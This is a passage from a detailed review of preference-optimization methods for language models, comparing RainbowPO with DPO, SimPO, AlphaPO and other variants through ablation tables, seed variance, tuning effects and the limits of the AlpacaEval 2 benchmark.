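| + length normalization | 44.27 | 42.37 | 61.37 | 58.94 | 1,942 |
| + reference policy mixing | 47.45 | 45.89 | 61.91 | 58.07 | 1,890 |
| + warm-up change | 48.52 | 45.88 | 63.37 | 59.95 | 1,919 |
| + contextual scaling (RainbowPO) | 51.66 | 47.92 | 63.94 | 59.69 | 1,878 |
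| RainbowPO without mixing | 50.52 | 47.49 | 64.64 | 60.43 | 1,886 |
| RainbowPO without contextual scaling | 48.52 | 45.88 | 63.37 | 59.95 | 1,919 |
| RainbowPO without length normalization | 45.68 | 42.43 | 57.43 | 58.01 | 2,108 |

Length normalization has the strongest support. Removing it lowers the score by 5.98 points, far more than the 2.39 it added at the start, and lowers every other score too. Adding it to DPO also shortened the average answer by about a tenth.

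The row without contextual scaling repeats the result of the previous step, because scaling was the last component added. The gain from scaling depends on the judge. It is 3.14 points under GPT-4 Turbo but only 0.57 under Llama3-70B.

The evidence for mixing is much weaker. Adding it to LN-DPO gained 3.18 points, but removing it from RainbowPO loses only 1.14, and the Llama judge scores the model higher without it on both measures. The judge's preference for long answers can't explain this, because the two versions' answers differ in average length by only eight characters. Mixing raises RainbowPO's average over all four scores, the measure used for the single components, by just 0.03 points.

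The two figures differ partly because they have different starting points. Mixing was first added to a model that scored 44.27%. In the removal test, the model without mixing already had contextual scaling and the new warm-up, and scored 50.52%. Mixing and scaling both affect how soon a pair counts as learned in the loss, so some of their benefit may overlap.

Overlap cannot fully explain the results, though. The table below sorts the LN-DPO runs by their extra components and their warm-up. The paper does not list the settings for its removal tests, so the run without mixing is assumed to have kept RainbowPO's other settings.

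| Added to LN-DPO | Warm-up of 10% | Warm-up of 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.27 | not reported |
| Mixing | 47.45 | 48.52 |
| Contextual scaling | 45.92 | 50.52 |
| Both | not reported | 51.66 |

The experiments give conflicting evidence about how mixing and scaling interact. Mixing adds 3.18 points without scaling and 1.14 with it, which suggests that their benefits overlap. But scaling adds 1.65 points without mixing and 3.14 with it, which suggests that they reinforce each other. Both comparisons would measure the same interaction if everything else were equal, so the conflict must come from the warm-up or from chance differences between runs. The new warm-up appears to add 1.07 points to the model with mixing but 4.60 to the model with scaling.

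The change in warm-up may be too small to have such an effect. The paper's lists of settings don't include a batch size. With a batch of 128 pairs, which Meng and colleagues used, three epochs over 60,000 pairs take about 1,400 steps, so a 10% warm-up lasts about 140 steps. If Zhao and colleagues used a similar batch size, the two warm-ups were nearly the same, and most of the 4.60 points would be variation between runs. Running the two missing combinations and repeating the others would show whether warm-up has this effect.

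### Comparisons with other methods

The comparison after one epoch covers six other methods. One of them, KTO, learns from single answers labeled good or bad and does not need pairs.

| Method | LC, 1 epoch | Raw, 1 epoch | LC, 3 epochs | Raw, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 22.91 | 22.59 | – | – |
| CPO | 31.89 | 34.92 | – | – |
| IPO | 34.80 | 34.52 | – | – |
| KTO | 35.61 | 33.19 | – | – |
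| DPO | 37.95 | 37.36 | 43.65 | 43.94 |
| SimPO | 47.96 | 41.17 | 48.40 | 44.57 |
| RainbowPO | 48.08 | 42.53 | 51.66 | 47.92 |

After one epoch, RainbowPO and SimPO are effectively tied. RainbowPO leads by 0.12 points, but SimPO leads on the Llama judge's LC win rate, 61.94% to 61.36%. ORPO barely changed the model's score, which was 22.92% before preference training. ORPO is partly meant to replace supervised fine-tuning, which Llama3-8B-Instruct has already had.

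RainbowPO pulls ahead of SimPO with more training. Between one and three epochs, RainbowPO gained 3.58 points and DPO gained 5.70, while SimPO gained 0.44. After three epochs, RainbowPO beat SimPO by 3.26 points and was also ahead on both of the Llama judge's scores. Meng and colleagues found that a single epoch was generally best for every method they tried, so whether extra epochs help seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

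DPO scores 43.65% with the 150-step warm-up, the only listed change from the baseline run, which scores 41.88%. The higher score is the fairer one to compare with RainbowPO, and it reduces RainbowPO's advantage over DPO from 9.8 points to 8.0. It also leaves LN-DPO, which used the old warm-up, only 0.62 points ahead of plain DPO.

Zhao and colleagues also trained RainbowPO for one to four epochs with all other settings fixed. It scored 46.36% after one epoch, 50.88% after two, 51.66% after three and 50.61% after four. Most of the gain came from the second epoch, and scores after two, three and four epochs differed little. The one-epoch score is 1.72 points below the 48.08% in the comparison with other methods, and would have placed RainbowPO behind SimPO. The settings in this test had been tuned for three epochs, so separate tuning for the one-epoch run in the comparison may explain the gap.

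RainbowPO's score of 51.66% is about two standard errors above parity with GPT-4 Turbo, and Zhao and colleagues describe this result as surpassing GPT-4 Turbo. RainbowPO's raw win rate is 47.92%, which is below parity.

### Chance, tuning and scope

The LC win rates have standard errors of about 0.8 points. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points. RainbowPO's lead over SimPO after three epochs is about three times that size, while the 1.14-point difference from mixing is about one standard error. Comparing two models instruction by instruction could give a tighter estimate, because both respond to the same instructions.

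These errors don't include variation between training runs, which occurs because the random seed changes details such as data order. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their results include no direct estimate of this variation.

Other experiments give different estimates of how much scores vary between seeds. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 versions of DPO on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five seeds per method. Plain DPO had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. ORPO's average lead of 4.12 points over DPO was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. However, 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss under every seed, so the spread may not all come from training. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports much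 smaller standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not about DPO, variation from training was roughly twice as large as the error usually quoted.

If RainbowPO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points per run, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.7, and a lead of 3.26 points would be hard to attribute to chance. At 2.27 points per run, the standard deviation of the difference would be 3.2, and such a lead would not be unusual. None of the three studies measured variation between seeds on AlpacaEval 2, so neither per-run figure applies directly to RainbowPO. The judge also adds some noise. *SGDPO* (2025) had GPT score identical answers repeatedly and found notably more variation on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench, which also uses a model as judge.

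The best scores are probably somewhat too high, because Zhao and colleagues chose settings by their AlpacaEval 2 results and then reported results on the same 805 instructions. If five settings were equally good and each measured score had a random error of 0.8 points, the highest of the five scores would be about 0.9 points too high. RainbowPO has more settings to choose than DPO, so it has more chances to benefit from this effect. Tuning on a separate set of instructions would have avoided the problem.

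The learning rate complicates the result for length normalization. Zhao and colleagues write that they kept it fixed and searched only for the best $\beta$ when they added this component, but their list of settings gives $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the DPO baseline and $10^{-6}$ for LN-DPO. Using a separate rate for each method is reasonable, since Meng and colleagues found that the best learning rate differs between methods and greatly affects scores. But the gain of 2.39 points is then the combined effect of both changes. Running plain DPO at the higher rate would show how much comes from length normalization alone.

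*RainbowPO* also ran SimPO with different settings from those its inventors used. For the same starting model, Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2.5$ and a margin of 1.4, while *RainbowPO* used $\beta = 10$ and a margin of 0.1. Relative to $\beta$, the original margin is 56 times larger. The smaller margin came from a search, so the SimPO run was not necessarily weak, but it tested a rather different version of the method.

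Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their study is narrow. They suggest testing models of other sizes and families, such as Gemma and Mistral, as well as other benchmarks and skills such as reasoning, which they say they lacked the computing resources and time to do. The choice of benchmark could matter a great deal. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO, its GSM8K score fell from 68.7% to 49.8%, a loss that AlpacaEval 2 would not show.

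The RainbowPO paper also reports that some combinations of components improve performance by more than the sum of their separate gains, but it has no mathematical explanation for this. It also has no explanation for why RainbowPO gains more than SimPO from extra epochs. Its list of limitations does not mention random seeds or the use of one benchmark for both tuning and testing.

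## What other groups' comparisons show

RainbowPO's 51.66% was the highest score in its own paper, but Meng and colleagues had reported 53.7% for SimPO in July 2024, about three months before the RainbowPO preprint. They used the same model and training recipe, and also ranked the answers with ArmoRM. *AlphaPO* reports a second SimPO run with the same settings, which scored 51.66%, coincidentally the same as RainbowPO.

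### The same model and recipe

The table gives LC win rates from the three papers. Meng and colleagues and *AlphaPO* trained for one epoch.

| Method | Meng and colleagues | *AlphaPO* | *RainbowPO*, 1 epoch | *RainbowPO*, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2 | 47.19 | 37.95 | 43.65 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 51.66 | 47.96 | 48.40 |
| AlphaPO | – | 53.01 | – | – |
| RainbowPO | – | – | 48.08 | 51.66 |

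Scores from different papers are not exactly comparable. Zhao and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.7, while the other two groups used 0.9, which makes the choice of each token more random. The untrained model also scored about three points lower in *RainbowPO* than in Meng and colleagues' evaluation. Subtracting the starting score, a crude correction, makes the best results nearly equal. RainbowPO gained 28.7 points in three epochs, and Meng and colleagues' SimPO gained 27.7 in one. The published scores therefore do not show that RainbowPO is better than a well-tuned SimPO, which needs less training and no reference policy.

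The DPO results are harder to reconcile. *AlphaPO* lists $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, the same values as Zhao and colleagues' baseline. Its DPO model scored 47.19% after one epoch, while their two runs scored 41.88% (with the original warm-up) and 43.65% (with the longer warm-up used in the table) after three. Their lower starting score could explain about three points of the difference. If the rest comes from a weak baseline, RainbowPO's advantage over DPO is smaller than it appears.

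The two SimPO runs used the same settings but differ by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, which also gives a rough idea of how reproducible its results are. The gap includes the effect of anything that differed between the two groups, not just the random seed. It is larger than the 1.14 points that mixing contributed to the full RainbowPO, but smaller than RainbowPO's 3.26-point lead over SimPO.

SimPO's margin may account for some of that lead. Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$ for this recipe. *AlphaPO* and *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) list equivalent settings, but Zhao and colleagues list $\gamma = 0.1$. A pair's weight in SimPO training is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta_\theta)$, which falls to one half when the preferred answer's average log probability exceeds the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta$. At that point, the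 preferred answer's typical token is 35% more likely than the rejected answer's if $\gamma = 3$, but only 1% more likely if $\gamma = 0.1$, so training starts to ease off much sooner with the smaller margin.

The difference may be smaller than it looks. *AlphaPO* lists the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ instead of $\gamma$, as SimPO's published code does. If Zhao and colleagues' 0.1 is also a ratio, their margin was 1, which is a third of Meng and colleagues' margin instead of a thirtieth.

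AlphaPO improves on SimPO without a reference policy. It replaces the log probability in SimPO's reward with

$$r_\alpha(y) = \beta\,\frac{1 - e^{-\alpha \ell_\theta(y)}}{\alpha},$$

where $\ell_\theta(y)$ is again the answer's average log probability. This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with RainbowPO's mixing weight. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the formula becomes SimPO's reward. A positive $\alpha$ makes the reward steeper for unlikely answers. At the chosen value of 0.25, the slope is 1.22 times SimPO's for an average log probability of −0.8, and 1.49 times for −1.6.

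The change added 1.35 points in the ArmoRM setting, which is within the variation between the two SimPO runs. It added 3.32 points when a weaker reward model, PairRM, ranked the answers. A quite different modification can therefore produce a gain over SimPO the size of RainbowPO's.

### Eight methods after equal tuning

These comparisons involve few methods, and most of the newer ones were tuned by their inventors. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods and tuned each over at least six values of $\beta$, usually with several learning rates. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a base model without chat training, on about 208,000 example conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback with each preference loss.

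Two of the eight methods, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine supervised and preference training in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues split that training into two stages and added a $\beta$ to both methods' losses, so that all eight methods had the same stages and a comparable setting to tune.

They divided the methods by how the loss uses the two answers. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judges answers to 500 mostly technical questions, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

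| Method | Type of loss | Length norm. | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | no | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | no | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | yes | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | yes | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | no | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | no | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | no | 15.2 | 31.0 |
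| ASFT | pointwise | yes | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the leading pairwise methods had length-controlled win rates of about 28%, compared with about 23% for the leading pointwise methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the pairwise-pointwise split by considering all 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. For Llama 3.1 8B, that split gave the most extreme result of the 70 on every metric (p ≈ 0.014). The pattern also appeared with Mistral 7B but was much weaker with a 3B model. On an easy summarization task, nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons.

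Their explanation is that scores can be high or low for a prompt as a whole. Raising both answers' scores equally changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, so they suggest that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity on such shifts instead of on difficult pairs. A toy experiment with small networks supports this explanation, which remains a hypothesis for language models.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the other methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. The mathematics results fit this conclusion well, since DPO had the highest average with both the 7B and 14B Qwen models. The Arena-Hard results fit it less well, since SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points, although each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.9 points.

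Whether a loss is pairwise mattered most in this comparison, and all the losses that RainbowPO's components can produce are pairwise. The two length-normalized pairwise methods, SimPO and ORPO, averaged about two points more on Arena-Hard than DPO and IPO. This is mild support at best for length normalization, because SimPO and ORPO also lack a reference policy. ASFT, which is also length-normalized, came last.

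### Twenty variants on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared 20 methods using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and preference pairs made from GSM8K problems. None was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.76%, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.54 points.

The experiment found no variant significantly better than DPO, but it could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points, which is about what Zhao and colleagues report for single components. With 19 comparisons against DPO, each had to reach p < 0.0026 to count as significant. If a variant's results vary between seeds as much as DPO's, it would need to lead by about six points to meet that threshold with five seeds.

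SimPO probably did poorly because its $\beta$ was too low. The paper describes the variants as using their published default settings, but it lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 2 to 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight of a pair hardly depends on whether the model has learned it, so training keeps pushing apart answers that the model already ranks correctly. As the preferred answer's lead rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the weight falls only from 0.63 to 0.61. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, it falls from almost 1 to 0.12.

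Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweep supports this objection. For mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the best $\beta$ for SimPO was 20, which is 200 times larger. Even after tuning, SimPO scored lower than DPO on GSM8K in that experiment (78.9% against 83.0%).

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, SimPO was the worst preference method at the 1.5B model size but the best at 7B, where it scored 85.82% on GSM8K against 83.85% for DPO. The listed settings are the same at both sizes, so a poor choice of $\beta$ does not always produce a poor ranking. The 7B lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, counting only the sampling error from the 1,319 test problems. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but a check at 3B found little difference between LoRA and full training, so the paper attributes the reversal to model size.

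Part of the reversal comes from formatting, because the main GSM8K score requires the answer in a particular form. At 7B, SimPO scored 4.9 points higher under this strict rule than under a flexible one, while a model with only supervised training scored 3.9 points lower. The ranking at 7B therefore partly reflects how well each method taught the model to format its answers.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) shows no such collapse of SimPO in small models. Llama-3.2-3B's average score over eight kinds of task was 6.33 before preference training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.62 after SimPO. Both methods slightly lowered SmolLM-3B's score. ORPO had the highest average of the 20 variants on GSM8K, but here it reduced the Llama model's score to 2.12.

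### Evidence on single components

Meng and colleagues used Mistral-7B to run the closest outside tests of length normalization and the margin. They trained their Mistral-Base model on existing UltraFeedback answers. They trained their Mistral-Instruct model on answers it had written itself, as in RainbowPO, but used PairRM to rank those answers. The table gives length-controlled (LC) win rates.

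| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO without a margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |

Length normalization raised DPO's score by 5.9 points in the Mistral-Base setting and lowered it by 5.1 in the Mistral-Instruct setting. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the Mistral-Base pairs had a strong length bias, while the preferred and rejected answers in the Mistral-Instruct pairs were similar in length. Zhao and colleagues gained 2.39 points by adding length normalization to DPO, but this result is therefore not general, even for models trained on their own answers.

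SimPO depends on length normalization much more than DPO does, because DPO's reference policy already cancels part of the effect of length. Meng and colleagues found that, after training, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.34 for SimPO with it, and 0.59 for DPO.

This helps explain why removing length normalization hurt RainbowPO more than adding it helped DPO. RainbowPO's loss puts only a quarter of the usual weight on the reference policy, so it resembles SimPO's loss more than DPO's.

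*AlphaPO* says that SimPO's length normalization inspired a change in Tulu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. Tulu 3 therefore adopted one component rather than RainbowPO itself. Neither *AlphaPO* nor Gorbatovski and colleagues rerun RainbowPO, though both cite it, and it is not among the 20 variants tested on GSM8K.

The margin results agree with the finding in *RainbowPO* that a constant margin helps SimPO but does little for DPO or harms it. DPO's reference policy already supplies a margin for each pair, as Meng and colleagues point out, so a constant one adds less.

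Several groups found that an added supervised loss lowers scores from model judges. It lowered LN-DPO's score by 4.37 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Meng and colleagues added it to SimPO for Llama3-8B-Instruct, and the LC win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues applied ORPO to a model that had already had supervised training, the resulting model scored 24.1% without the supervised term and 13.4% with it.

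On the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, however, adding the supervised term raised the score of Meng and colleagues' SimPO model from 55.7% to 64.1%. In the 1.5B experiments, supervised training alone beat DPO on the same benchmark by about five points. Zhao and colleagues' rejection of the supervised term therefore holds for the chat benchmark they used, but may not hold for other goals.

The evidence on reference policies is less direct. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (December 2025) found that one reference model worked better than several combined. All of its reference models were real language models, whereas RainbowPO mixes one real model with a constant margin, so the result is not direct evidence against RainbowPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO and IPO, which both use a reference policy, did better than SimPO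 and ORPO when the starting model had seen only 1–5% of the supervised data, but this advantage disappeared with more data. Llama3-8B-Instruct has had extensive chat training, so this finding gives little reason to expect a large benefit from using a reference policy with it.

Contextual scaling has the least outside evidence. The most similar of the 20 variants is BetaDPO, which adjusts $\beta$ during training. It scored 4.02 points below DPO, but its training was unstable and the difference was not significant.

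### What AlpacaEval 2 can miss

A model can score well on AlpacaEval 2 despite large losses in other abilities. After Meng and colleagues released the SimPO model that scored 53.7%, users reported that it had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The group then repeated the training at lower learning rates and tested the models on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

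| Llama3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 LC | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.1 points but lowered the GSM8K score by 19.6. Anyone choosing by AlpacaEval 2 alone would pick the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues trained LN-DPO at that rate, for three epochs instead of one, so their models may have had similar losses. Such losses don't always occur. Gemma 2 9B reached 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after SimPO training with almost no change on GSM8K.

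Differences between methods can also shrink on another chat benchmark. In the ArmoRM setting, SimPO led DPO by 5.5 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate but by only 1.3 on Arena-Hard. *AlphaPO* reported nearly equal Arena-Hard scores for the two methods, 35.4% and 35.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues' two models had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO's advantage came from the length correction, since its answers averaged 1,777 characters and DPO's averaged 2,000. Arena-Hard has no such correction and may favor longer answers.

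The length correction does not account for headings or lists, so a judge's preference for a particular layout can still affect the LC win rate. One of Meng and colleagues' examples shows how layout can change with training. Asked which language Argentines speak, their SimPO-trained Llama3-8B-Instruct named Spanish and added a numbered list of features of the local dialect. They describe this answer as better formatted and more detailed than GPT-4 Turbo's. Some users would value the extra detail, but others would want only the name of the language.

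Human votes suggest that AlpacaEval 2 gains are partly real but can overstate a model's standing. The SimPO-trained Gemma model scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, far above the 55.0% of an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote, SimPO training moved Gemma from 36th place to 25th, the highest of any model under ten billion parameters. That is still well below the position that a 72.4% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo might suggest.

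Choosing settings by benchmark score adds to the problem, and the practice is not unique to RainbowPO. *AlphaPO* describes researchers tuning SimPO's learning rate, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to raise the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then selecting the final model by that win rate. SimPO's published scores are therefore also likely to be somewhat too high.
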